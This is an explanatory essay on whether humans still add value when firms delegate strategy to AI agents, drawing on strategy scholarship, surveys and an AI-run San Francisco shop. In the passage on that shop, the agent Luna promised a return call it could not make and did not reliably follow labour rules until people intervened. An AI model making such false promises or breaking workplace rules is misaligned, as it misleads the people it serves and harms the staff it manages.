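# Do People Add Value Once Strategy Is Delegated to AI Agents?

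## What it means to delegate strategy and for people to add value

A firm delegates its strategy to artificial intelligence (AI) when it gives an AI system the right to choose how the firm competes: what it sells, to whom, at what prices and with which resources. Strategy scholars, economists and the companies that build such systems disagree about what people can still contribute. Some expect little, while others hold that people supply theories, goals and checks that AI cannot. In *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a mathematical study of a market run by AI agents, Neshenko and colleagues (2026) assume that people can help and ask whether they would.

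A chain of household goods shops, for example, might use an agent that works in three steps, following the pattern Neshenko and colleagues describe. The agent first assembles candidate plans from the price rules, product ranges, suppliers and delivery options in the firm's databases. It then forecasts how each plan would affect demand, margins and customer retention over, say, the next two years, and selects the plan with the highest expected cash flow. If the databases hold one plan built on the lowest price and another built on high quality, the agent may combine them into a third that the chain has never tried, offering decent quality at a fairly low price. The shops carry out the selected plan, and the agent uses the sales figures to correct its forecasts.

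This agent chooses a business model, which is the firm's set of activities and the resources that support them. Bohnsack and de Wet (2025), in *AI is the Strategy*, borrow an analogy from two earlier management scholars: strategy is designing and building a car, the business model is the car, and tactics are how one drives it. An algorithm that changes the price of detergent by a few cents every hour is making tactical decisions, while the household-goods agent is making strategic ones because it redesigns the business model. The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, counts recurring decisions about prices or budgets as strategic once they determine the firm's competitive posture.

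### Advising, deciding with approval, deciding alone

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) use "AI agent" to mean a system that takes a general instruction, then forms and carries out a complex plan with little supervision. In Bohnsack and de Wet's marketing example, a chatbot drafts the copy that a marketer asks for, while an agent finds the customers, writes to them, reads the replies and changes its approach.

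Such a system can do a lot of work and still have no authority over strategy. Delegation means giving an AI agent the right to make a choice, not only to advise on it. In the household-goods chain, the agent advises if it shows a manager five plans with forecasts and she picks one. It decides with approval if it picks the plan and the shops wait for her signature before acting on it. It decides alone if the shops act on its plan without her approval and she reads about the results afterwards.

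Csaszar and colleagues set out a finer scale, modelled on a career. An AI acting as an analyst gathers and summarises information, and one acting as an associate proposes options, but neither makes decisions. An AI acting as a unit manager makes recurring decisions within explicit limits, such as a budget. At the top of the scale, an AI acting as a chief executive proposes or carries out acquisitions, market entries and changes of business model.

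Delegation is harder to identify when a manager must approve an AI agent's plans. A manager who works through the forecasts and rejects one plan in five is still making the choice. If she signs everything within a minute, the firm has delegated the choice in practice, even if she formally holds the authority.

According to Csaszar and colleagues, how far up the scale a firm will go depends on whether it can score the AI's decisions credibly and often, contain or reverse mistakes, and state what a good result is, and on whether someone can answer for the outcome. A weekly price change meets all four conditions fairly easily. A move upmarket does badly on the first two, since the results may take years to appear and the old customers may not come back. They therefore expect AI to enter strategy where performance is easiest to measure, and depth of reasoning to matter less.

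### Measuring what a person contributes

The human contribution to a delegated choice is the result with a person involved, minus the result of the AI acting alone, minus the cost of involving the person:

Human contribution = V(person and AI) − V(AI alone) − cost

V is the value of the result, measured by a standard that the firm's owners set and that is the same in both terms. The cost includes the person's time and any delay.

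Suppose the agent chooses a plan for each of 100 product lines, and a right plan earns $100,000 a year more than a wrong one. The agent gets 90 lines right on its own. A manager doing the whole job herself would get only 70 right. Instead, she reviews the agent's choices and makes an override, replacing the agent's choice with her own, wherever she feels sure it is wrong. She corrects 6 of the 10 errors but replaces 2 of the 90 right choices with wrong ones. The firm now has 94 right plans, worth an extra $400,000. If her review costs $150,000, she contributes $250,000, even though she is far worse at the task than the agent.

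Her colleague is much better at it and would get 90 lines right unaided, the same as the agent. But he learned the trade from the same sales data as the agent and tends to get the same lines wrong. His review corrects 2 errors and spoils 1 good choice. These changes bring in $100,000, but the review costs $150,000, so the firm loses $50,000.

Whether a reviewer adds value depends on how often she repairs an error and how often she introduces one. Her solo score does not appear in the formula, so knowing that she is worse than the AI, or that she is good at the task, does not settle the question. Hadfield and Koh report a model by Zhong (2025) based on the ratio of these two rates. In that model, for simple two-way decisions with a known right answer, whoever has the higher ratio should decide later in the chain. Hadfield and Koh add that nothing guarantees a human the last place.

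A person's contribution can disappear when the agent improves, even if these two rates stay the same. The first manager repairs 60% of the errors she meets and spoils about 2.2% of the good choices, a ratio of 27 to 1. With an agent that is right 90 times in 100, there are nine good choices for every bad one, so any ratio above 9 improves the result before costs. With an agent that is right 99 times in 100, she repairs 0.6 plans per 100 on average and spoils 2.2. Any measured human contribution therefore applies to a particular person working with a particular AI, and it may disappear with the next model. It can also be negative from the start, as in a fact-checking experiment cited by Hadfield and Koh, in which full delegation to AI did better than people and AI together.

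### Three claims that the debate runs together

In the example, "the AI alone" still depended on people, who had told the agent to maximise cash flow, filled its databases and drawn up the list of 100 product lines. People who argue about whether humans add value often have different parts of this arrangement in mind.

One claim is that people improve the delegated choice itself, as the first manager does. This is the easiest claim to test because a researcher can compare results with and without the reviewer.

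A separate claim is that people perform a function the firm has not delegated. They set the goal, decide which options the agent may consider, check that its conduct is legal, and answer for the result. Neshenko and colleagues give a retail example. Marketing managers discover that customers mean different things by "high quality", so they add that distinction to the agent's records, along with a new family of plans aimed at particular groups. The agent still makes the choice, and the managers do not override it, but they have given it more plans to choose from.

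Evidence for one of these claims has little bearing on the other. An experiment in which human reviewers made an agent's choices worse would not show whether people add value by setting goals. Similarly, a legal rule that a person must answer for a contract does not show that this person improves it. The claim about undelegated functions has a weak form, that people set goals and admit options today, and a strong form, that only people could do so. The weak form describes how firms use AI and does not establish the strong one.

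Another claim is that people could add value but will not. Suppose the chain's agent has found a plan that earns well year after year. A manager suspects that a better one exists, but trying it would risk a year of profit and her bonus. If she doesn't try it, her actual contribution is zero, even though her potential contribution may be positive. Neshenko and colleagues concentrate on this possibility. Managers could also fail to contribute because they defer to the AI. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports a survey in which executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI over themselves. But people who report such trust in a survey may not leave a poor strategy in place, and their trust would do no harm where the AI really is the better judge.

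### Prediction and judgement

Much of the argument about goals uses "prediction" and "judgement" as the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb define them. Prediction is estimating what will happen, and judgement is deciding how much each possible outcome matters. This differs from everyday speech, in which a manager with good judgement is often one who forecasts well.

Suppose the household-goods chain is considering replacing its loyalty discounts with a paid membership. The agent predicts a 70% chance that yearly profit rises by $3 million and a 30% chance that many long-standing customers leave in anger. If the owners put the loss of those customers at $4 million, the expected value of the change is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 4 = $0.9 million, and they should go ahead. If they put it at $10 million, the expected value is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 10 = −$0.9 million, and they should keep the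 discounts. The same forecast leads to opposite decisions depending on how much the owners value those customers.

Csaszar and colleagues divide the work similarly. In their scheme, AI generates forecasts and estimates the effects of actions, while people define which outcomes are relevant and weigh the trade-offs, "at least for now".

Judgement in this sense does not require a person at every decision. Owners can write their valuation into the agent's objective once, as they do in the model of Neshenko and colleagues, where each agent maximises its firm's discounted cash flow. But Hadfield and Koh compare an AI's objective to an incomplete contract, because the designer cannot specify the right behaviour for every situation. The agent may therefore pursue something slightly different from what its owner wanted. If the chain's owners never thought about angry long-standing customers, for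 example, their objective does not account for them. Computer scientists are working on agents that might learn to infer such valuations from the owners' past choices, so the boundary between the two kinds of work can move.

### How far firms had delegated strategy by late 2026

Surveys from 2026 show firms handing many decisions to agents, but few of those decisions are strategic in the sense used here. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* reports that about two in ten respondents to McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) said their organisations were scaling AI agents. In the breakdown by department in IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, strategy and corporate finance was at 5%, tied for lowest with two other functions, compared with 8% for marketing and sales and 9% for service operations. The 5% probably overstates how much strategy is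 delegated, because an agent that prepares market research for the strategy department counts towards it.

EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) gives a much larger number. In its December survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, 41% of their organisations let agents "make or approve material business decisions". EY's examples are starting financial transactions (21%) and signing and executing contracts (19%). A firm can grant these serious powers without letting an agent decide which markets to enter. In the past year, 99% of the organisations had at least one agent problem or near miss that required someone to step in, though the survey did not measure how severe these were.

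Delegation can also shrink. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents allowed some changes to live software after automated checks, without human review, or were preparing to within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The question was about software, not strategy, and such a steep fall in one month may partly reflect differences in who responded.

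Neshenko and colleagues say they know of no AI system deployed as an "end-to-end" strategist, one that proposes, evaluates and selects a firm's whole strategy. These surveys contain no counterexample among established companies. Bohnsack and de Wet describe a start-up, Swan AI, whose three founders want to reach $30 million in yearly revenue with AI agents and no further staff, but its agents find and pursue sales leads inside a business that the founders designed. Bohnsack and de Wet's example of an established company that runs itself is a hypothetical version of the airline Ryanair.

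The nearest thing to an exception is Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. The start-up Andon Labs opened it in April 2026 and put an agent named Luna in charge. According to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), Luna in effect acts as chief executive, deciding what to sell and at what price. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a broader claim by Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, that the company's shops and cafés run with no human decision-makers.

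Luna's own output describes an arrangement closer to deciding with human approval. According to the agent's answers in Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, changes to opening hours, large capital spending and policy shifts go to a human board for approval. *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post under Luna's name, likewise describes most daily decisions as going ahead without human input and "strategic uncertainties" as going to the board. A language model's account of itself is weak evidence, and in the Sherwood News interview Luna had to apologise for promising a return call that it had no means of making. But outside reports also describe people stepping in. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Andon Labs intervened several times because the agent did not reliably follow labour rules. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026)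 reports that Luna dismissed an often-late employee only after being reminded of a policy the agent had written itself.

All three kinds of human role appear in this shop. By Luna's account, a board member questioned its habit of reordering bottled water and it cancelled the order, so a person improved a delegated choice. Andon Labs kept responsibility for enforcing labour law and acting as the staff's legal employer. Luna also says the board once told it to stop deferring so much and make the call, so people with the power to decide preferred not to use it.

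None of this puts a number on the human contribution. Etailment reports that after five months, a little over $60,000 of the $100,000 starting budget remained, with revenue of about $20,000 and a similar sum spent on the AI. The agent and its board produced those results together, and nobody has run the same shop without the board. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson advises large companies to let an AI run a shadow copy of the business alongside the real one and see where it fails. That would give at least a rough estimate of what the AI achieves alone, although a shadow company can't lose real customers.

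## The case that people will have little left to add

The case against human strategists begins with an argument about experts and formulas that long predates AI agents. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of a statistical formula, on questions such as which prisoners would break parole and which students would get good grades. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the professionals in every study.

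### Consistent rules against expert discretion

Many of the formulas were crude. In the earliest comparison, published in 1928, the sociologist Burgess took 3,000 Illinois parolees and counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They predicted success slightly better than the count did and failure much worse, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, counsellors predicted college freshmen's grades after interviewing them and reading their test results and an eight-page personal record. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the high school record predicted women's grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

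In 1996, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies that compared professionals' predictions with a formula's, mostly about health and human behaviour but also about outcomes such as bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the professionals were clearly better in 8. A clear difference meant roughly 60% correct against 50%. The professionals had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Their experience and training made almost no difference. Grove and Meehl were partly looking for fields where professionals reliably do better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common.

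The psychologist Daniel Kahneman attributed much of the problem to noise, meaning random variation in judgement. Kahneman (2019) writes in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* that people who see the same thing twice do not respond the same way twice. The Los Angeles Review of Books' review of *Noise*, his book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gives mood and weather as reasons one person's judgement changes from one occasion to the next.

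Suppose a manager at the household-goods chain forecasts first-year sales of new products. If she always gave price, season and brand the same weights, her forecasts would typically miss by $30,000, because those weights are imperfect. But she worries more about price after a bad quarter and gives brand more weight when she is in a good mood, which adds a random error of $40,000. The two errors are independent, so their squares add, and her total error is √(30,000² + 40,000²) = $50,000. A formula that copied her usual weights would miss by only $30,000, although it contains nothing she didn't know, and even a formula with an error of $45,000 would be more accurate than she is.

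Kahneman describes a test of this mechanism in which researchers collect a large number of predictions from each clinician and fit an equation to them, without using the outcomes. The equation then predicts the outcomes better than the clinician does. He advised, "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible." Where that is impossible, he wanted people to imitate an algorithm by following a disciplined procedure. The economist Arnold Kling observes in *Should Humans Be More Like Machines?* that reducing noise amounts to asking people to behave like machines, and that machines are better at that.

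The equation also leaves out good reasons for departing from the usual weights. If the manager cuts one forecast because she has heard that the road past the shop will close for six months, the equation won't account for the closure. Copying her usual weights therefore helps only when her departures from them contain more noise than knowledge. That seems to be common when people make many similar predictions and later learn the answers. But a firm changes its business model far less often, and it sees the result only of the plan it adopts.

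Unlike Kahneman's equations, today's agents can also give different answers to the same question. MIT Sloan quotes him in 2018 as saying that the big advantage of algorithms is "that they don't have noise", which is true of a fixed equation. In *Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate* (2026), a collection of short essays by seven scholars, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman notes that the consistency of AI output has not kept pace with its capability. But a firm can run an agent a hundred times and average the answers, which it can't do with a manager.

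### Strategy as a search problem

Felipe Csaszar, a strategy professor at the University of Michigan, gives a more direct argument in the same collection. He describes strategy as choosing actions now that create superior value later, which organisations do through three operations. Representation is how they picture the problem. For example, the household-goods chain might see its market as a trade-off between price and quality. Search is looking for alternative plans, and aggregation is combining several people's judgements into one decision.

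Managers can keep only so many variables in mind and study only so many plans, and their committees suffer from social friction. Csaszar expects AI to loosen each of these limits by using more complex representations, searching far more widely and consulting panels of simulated experts. In the system he imagines, one agent proposes a plan, another attacks it, and others simulate the reactions of competitors and customers. The system then revises the plan and repeats the process. He dismisses the idea of a chief executive asking a chatbot what to do as a caricature.

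He then turns to chess and Go, where programs became superhuman by combining a relatively rough method of scoring positions with a search through billions of moves. A simple calculation shows how quantity can make up for poor judgement. Suppose the values of possible plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $1 million. A strategist scores n plans, with errors that also follow a bell curve, and adopts the plan with the highest score. Then:

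Expected gain over an average plan = ρ × m(n) × $1 million

Here ρ is the correlation between the plans' scores and their true values, and m(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve. m(n) is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million.

| Strategist | Accuracy (ρ) | Plans scored | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful manager | 0.9 | 10 | $1.4 million |
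| Rough AI evaluator | 0.5 | 10 | $0.8 million |
| Rough AI evaluator | 0.5 | 1,000 | $1.6 million |
| Rough AI evaluator | 0.5 | 1,000,000 | $2.4 million |

The manager judges each plan much better than the AI does, but the AI chooses a better plan than she does once it can score a thousand of them. Scoring a million plans instead of a thousand increases the gain from searching by only half.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator makes no extreme errors. Suppose instead that a fault gives one plan in 100,000 an absurdly high score. A manager who looks at ten plans will almost never see one, but a search through a million plans will find about ten and select one of them. If such plans are no better than average, the gain from searching disappears.

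### The missing performance signal

In chess, every game ends in a result that reveals such mistakes. Csaszar calls this kind of signal a gradient, a slope that a learning system can climb, and he considers its absence the main obstacle to AI strategists. Strategy has no agreed equivalent of winning or losing a game. He therefore says that AI can do strategy only if scholars make strategy verifiable, and he proposes three kinds of measurement:

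- prediction tasks with known answers, such as how a company's share price reacted to a strategic announcement or how a product launch turned out
- ratings in which human experts compare AI plans with human plans for novelty, feasibility and expected value
- tests of the abilities that a board would want in a chief executive, including causal reasoning and attitude to risk

These all measure something narrower than good strategy. A share price reaction is available within days, but it reflects what investors think of a move before anyone knows whether it worked. Expert ratings rely on the noisy human judges Kahneman wanted to replace. Csaszar's early evidence comes from such ratings, with investors rating business plans from a language model above those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a start-up accelerator.

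In the same collection, Mari Sako, a management scholar at Oxford, doubts that measurement will improve enough soon. She uses the economist Daron Acemoglu's idea of a "hard-to-learn" task, one with no simple link between an action and the desired outcome. What works depends on context, and there may be a vast number of relevant contexts. An AI might therefore learn little from a benchmark for product launches about whether a particular chain should move upmarket. Sako accepts that technology may eventually make hard tasks easy to learn, so her disagreement with Csaszar is partly about timing.

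Csaszar also answers Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who argue that a system trained on past data cannot do the forward-looking reasoning that strategy needs. He replies that humans, too, learn only from past experience. In his view, AI can reach new ideas by searching huge numbers of combinations, by having agents challenge one another's assumptions, and by joining language models to systems that reason and predict. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School adds that the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier aviation research. These replies show that learning from the past does not by itself rule out originality, but they don't show that AI can draw as much from past work as the Wright brothers did.

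Csaszar still expects hybrid systems of people and AI to make strategic decisions "for the foreseeable future". He would use AI where feedback is quick and outcomes are verifiable, and keep human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak. None of the five propositions he offers for testing predicts that AI alone will beat a person working with AI. He wants oversight because AI is still uneven across tasks, fluent answers make people overconfident, and some results are hard to check. These reasons may not last, and his programme of measurement would remove part of the case for keeping people if it succeeds.

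### Two ladders

In their introduction to the special issue, Csaszar and colleagues propose two separate ladders for AI in strategy, one for the depth of its causal reasoning and one for how much firms will delegate to it. The levels used for self-driving cars combine capability and delegation. The causal ladder takes its first three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: observing a pattern, intervening in it and imagining an alternative. Csaszar and colleagues add a fourth, in which the strategist builds a new model of how the business could work.

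| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prediction | What will happen if X continues? | Adjusting stock to projected demand |
| 2. Intervention | What happens if we do X? | Checking whether a delivery company's coupons cause purchases or go to people who would have bought anyway |
| 3. Extrapolation | What would happen if we did Y instead? | Apple extending its own chip design from phones to laptops |
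| 4. New model | What model would make Z possible? | Sam Walton designing Walmart around a supply-chain problem |

AI is strongest at the bottom of this ladder. At the top, it can recombine concepts and reveal hidden assumptions, but Csaszar and colleagues still call framing the problem and composing a theory to solve it "a distinctly human activity". If AI takes over tasks in order of the depth of reasoning they require, people will keep the task of creating new business models longest.

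The delegation ladder, which runs from analyst to chief executive, instead assumes that the AI's results are what count, however it obtains them. Csaszar and colleagues quote a quip attributed to Fred Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech recognition laboratory, that the recogniser got better every time he fired a linguist. The linguists understood language, but a system that learned from data and a clear measure of success did better without their rules. An AI might similarly produce good strategies without reasoning about causes the way a human strategist does.

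This is why they claim that measurability will matter more than depth. Their main analogy is algorithmic trading, where competition quickly pushed decisions to machines once an agreed measure showed that machines traded better. They acknowledge that strategy has slower feedback than trading, less definite goals and causes that are harder to identify.

The claim is difficult to test because tasks that need deeper reasoning usually also have results that are harder to measure. A demand forecast needs only level 1 reasoning and can be checked against the next month's sales. A new business model needs level 4, and its results may take years to appear, or never appear if the firm doesn't try it. Both ladders therefore predict that AI will take over forecasts early and business models late. McKinsey's finding that agents are more common in service operations than in strategy and corporate finance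 is consistent with both.

Less typical tasks could separate the two explanations. Extrapolating a trend in demand 20 years ahead takes little causal reasoning, but nobody can check the answer soon. Inventing a new kind of online promotion takes more causal reasoning, but a retailer could test it on 10,000 customers within a week. If firms delegate the promotion before the forecast, then how soon they can measure results matters more than how much causal reasoning a task takes. Csaszar and colleagues leave open which route AI will take.

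Even if the claim is right about which decisions firms will delegate, people may not improve the ones they keep. A board might keep control of market entry only because it can't verify the agent's work, and then choose worse markets than the agent would have chosen. People can also add value where results are easy to measure and delegation looks safest. Csaszar and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An agent judged on quarterly revenue might offer huge discounts that only bring forward the next quarter's sales. A person who notices this and changes the target adds value.

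### A tool that every firm can use

Another objection to AI strategists is that they may not give a firm a lasting advantage. In the standard account of why some firms stay more profitable than others, a resource gives such an advantage only if it is rare and hard to copy. The strategy scholar Jay Barney and his colleagues argue that AI will be neither, because every firm can obtain it. If the household-goods chain and its rival use the same agent to cut costs by 5%, competition may force both to cut prices by about as much. Their strategies may also become alike. The newsletter JumpLeap cites a *Harvard Business Review* article on "trendslop", the confident but generic strategic advice that researchers got from language models.

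Csaszar compares AI with the internet in 1995. Access was also spreading quickly then, but Amazon and Google saw what the technology made possible and built businesses protected by scale, network effects and their own data. Lakhani likewise expects the advantage to go to firms that learn fastest how to use AI. In *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, Neshenko and Ryall add that firms have strong incentives not to imitate each other, so even identical agents might lead them to distinct and profitable positions.

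These replies are persuasive about firms, but Csaszar's depends on somebody having the foresight to use a widely available tool in an unusual way. He writes that the question is "who can imagine what AI makes possible". At Amazon and Google, that foresight came from a person. If it still does, people have something important to add when they design the system, even if they later leave it alone. But a firm's own data could protect it without further human judgement.

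The equal-access objection also fails to show that human strategists add value. It concerns whether AI lets one firm beat another, whereas a person's contribution is the difference between how the same firm performs with and without them. Both chains could delegate everything to the same agent and earn the same modest profit, yet lose money if they rehired their managers. Equal access does raise the reward for a useful idea that the rival's agent lacks, but that idea could come from a manager, a supplier or another AI.

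### From "better on average" to "nothing to add"

Neshenko and Ryall write that "many AI advocates" question whether humans will ultimately add anything to functions they delegate to an agent, but name none. They say there would be "not much" left for people to do if AI could keep discovering highly profitable strategies indefinitely. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg attribute to "many scholars" the view that AI should or soon will replace humans in high-level thinking, because people are biased and can process only so much information. Both pairs of writers describe the view in order to examine or oppose it.

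Some people, including Elon Musk, state this view themselves. Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, reports Musk's prediction that the idea of humans once managing an economy will seem quaint. Musk owns an AI company, and his forecast covers the whole economy; he gives no specific account of strategy.

Kahneman called the brain a computer "made of meat" with no magic in it, and found it hard to imagine that, with enough data, anything would remain that only humans could do. He noted that AI was advancing faster than experts had expected, and thought robots would become wiser than people because they would take a broader view. He still allowed for some exceptions, concluding that there is not "very much" people can do that computers will never do.

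Even if he is right about what computers will be able to do, people could still add value, because a weaker judge can improve a stronger one by catching different errors, as the manager who reviewed 100 product lines did. The studies that Grove and Meehl counted compare human predictions with a formula's, so they don't measure what a person adds by correcting the formula. They do give grounds for pessimism, since professionals with extra information usually failed to make better predictions. Grove and Meehl also reject the reply that professionals "use both" methods, because in a particular case somebody has to combine the facts in one way or the other. A manager can change the outcome only by disagreeing with her agent, and the firm must then decide which of them to believe.

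The value of a strategy also depends on whether people carry it out. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, distinguishes the value of better decisions from the value of better coordination. Suppose an agent's plan would earn $10 million if fully carried out, but sceptical shop managers carry out only 70% of it. If earnings fall in proportion, the plan earns $7 million. A human executive's plan would earn only $8 million if fully carried out, but the same managers carry out 95% of it, so it earns $7.6 million. Her advantage would disappear if the managers came to trust the agent as much as they trust her.

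Kahneman saw no reason to reserve for people what Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call judgement, the weighing of outcomes. He suggested that a program could observe a person's choices and then choose better on that person's behalf, because it would apply the same preferences without noise. This is plausible for choices that resemble past ones, but the agent's choices still count as better only if they fit the preferences of the firm's owners. When a plan involves a trade-off the owners have never faced, such as closing the shops to sell only online, the agent has little to learn from and must guess what they want or ask them.

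## The case that people keep a role AI cannot fill

Scholars who expect people to keep a role in strategy give four reasons. Some argue that AI cannot invent the theory behind a new strategy. Others argue that somebody has to decide what counts as success, that somebody has to check the agent's work and answer for it, or that a strategist must convince the people who carry out the plan. Each reason could hold even if the others failed. An agent with brilliant theories would still need a goal, and shop managers could still ignore a sound plan because they didn't believe in it.

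### Theories about a future that has not happened

Teppo Felin, a strategy professor at the University of Utah, goes furthest, arguing in his essay for *Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate* that AI cannot do strategy "by construction". He thinks the limit comes from how AI works, so better products won't remove it. In his view, a strategy starts with a causal theory, a belief about why some untried action would create value. Suppose a manager at the household-goods chain thinks customers would rent things they use once a year, such as party tables and carpet cleaners. The chain has never rented anything out, so its sales records contain no evidence of demand for rentals. She has to work out why people buy these things and what they might prefer to do instead.

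Felin believes AI fails at this partly because it depends on past data, a reason Csaszar disputes. Felin's second reason is that AI looks for what works on average across a population, while a strategist needs to know what will work for one particular firm. The third is that AI combines elements that have appeared together before, without a theory of why a new combination would be profitable.

Felin and Holweg illustrate AI's dependence on past data with a thought experiment about a language model trained on all the scientific text available in 1633, the year Galileo stood trial for defending the theory that the earth moves round the sun. Felin writes that the model's answer to a question about Galileo would be that his theory was delusional and wrong. The model could summarise orthodox astronomy fluently, but it could not produce or judge a new theory.

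In the Galileo example, the model would have had the arguments for both sides, because scientific text from before 1633 includes the books of Copernicus, Kepler and Galileo himself. Most educated people in 1633 would also have given the orthodox answer. The thought experiment therefore distinguishes Galileo from nearly everyone else, human or machine. It supports a role for a rare person with an unusual theory, and most firms don't employ such a person.

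### Models that know nothing after 1930

Felin proposes a real test using time-locked language models, which developers train only on text from before a certain date. His example is Ranke-4B, from the University of Zurich. daily.dev describes it as a family of models with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. Its developers, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, present such models in *History LLMs* as a tool for historians. Researchers can't just tell a current model to forget everything after 1913 because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains, such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge.

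Felin argues that no AI, including these models, can reason usefully about the future, but he doesn't describe an experiment that tested this on them. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report early tests of talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text published before 1931. In one test, they showed it a few short programs in Python, a language invented about 60 years after its cutoff, and asked it to write others. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved a few, all with single-line programs or small changes to the examples. In its best answer, it was given a program that encoded a message by moving each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

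Changing one character falls far short of inventing a theory, but it is more than repeating what people wrote in 1930. Levine and colleagues found that such models slowly get better at the task as they grow. They also mention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a far harder test: whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

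A time-locked model that passed Hassabis's test would refute Felin, but a failure would tell us little about AI in general, because these models also fail at much easier tasks. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, talkie scored between 20 and 23 on knowledge questions, compared with 98 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, a current model. None of the time-locked models compared in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) is larger than talkie. Poor training text also limits them. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

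Errors in the training data can also make a time-locked model look cleverer than it is. Some text from after talkie's cutoff date slipped into its training data, so the model can describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany. A researcher could easily mistake that knowledge for foresight.

Stronger time-locked models are possible, but old text is scarce. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough to train a model that matches the original ChatGPT of 2022, so this method will not show whether the best current AI can come up with a new theory. It also tests only what a model can learn from reading. The household-goods agent receives new sales figures every week, and if its owners let it try rentals in two shops, it would soon have data from the trial that is not in any old text.

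### Investors who let AI screen start-ups

Felin's best business evidence comes from venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies and make most of their money from a few huge successes. Bocconi University reports that dozens of these investors had adopted AI to screen start-ups. The software predicts how a new start-up will do from patterns in the records of earlier ones.

In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli (2022) compared investors who adopted AI tools with investors who didn't. He explains in an interview with HEC Paris that he used the text of start-ups' business descriptions to measure "backward-similarity", or how closely a new business resembles earlier ones. Investors who adopted the tools shifted their money towards familiar kinds of business and became better at avoiding failures among them, but they also became less likely to back the rare start-ups that turned into major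 successes. Because investors who adopt AI may differ from others in many ways, Bonelli also used changes in automated screening that were plausibly unrelated to those differences. The results suggested that the tools caused the shift.

This fits Felin's claim well, but it doesn't by itself show that the tools cost investors money. Suppose a fund backs 100 start-ups. Without AI it gets 20 ordinary successes, worth $5 million each, and 2 major ones. With AI it gets 30 ordinary successes and 1 major one. If a major success is worth $100 million, the fund makes $300 million without AI and $250 million with it. But if a major success is worth $40 million, the fund makes $180 million without AI and $190 million with it.

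People also made the final decisions in both groups, so Bonelli did not compare people with AI acting alone. His study is good evidence that one kind of software, trained on past start-ups, draws its users towards similar ones. A person using such a tool could add value by deliberately looking elsewhere. The study does not establish whether the same is true of an agent that reads, reasons and runs trials.

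### Fallible experts and new combinations

Karim Lakhani concedes that the criticism of AI's causal reasoning is "technically correct", but he thinks it compares AI with an ideal that people don't meet either. Executives make a series of judgements from incomplete information and rarely apply pure causal logic. He argues that AI should be compared with human experts, and cites a study in which experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities and had a false-positive rate of about 31%.

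Using French administrative data, *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025) found that venture capitalists backed some predictably poor companies and passed over some predictably good ones. They gave too much weight to traits associated with success, such as a founder being male, having a degree from an elite school or working in Paris. Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* describes a similar result, in which investors spent millions of dollars on start-ups that an algorithm could have helped them avoid. People evidently rely on past patterns too, and their habits had already narrowed the range of founders they backed before Bonelli's software narrowed the range of businesses.

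Lakhani's other reply extends his point about the Wright brothers. He argues that if most innovation combines existing knowledge, AI's speed at searching combinations is a great advantage. Felin answers that speed is not enough. If a business model consists of 5 elements chosen from a list of 100, there are about 75 million possible combinations, nearly all of them useless. Felin thinks it takes a theory to pick out the few that deserve attention, and that the theory may also require an element that isn't on the list. The manager's rental idea would be such an element if the agent's database contained only ways of selling things. But people have written a great deal about renting, so a language model could suggest it too. Felin's point is stronger for ideas that nobody has written down.

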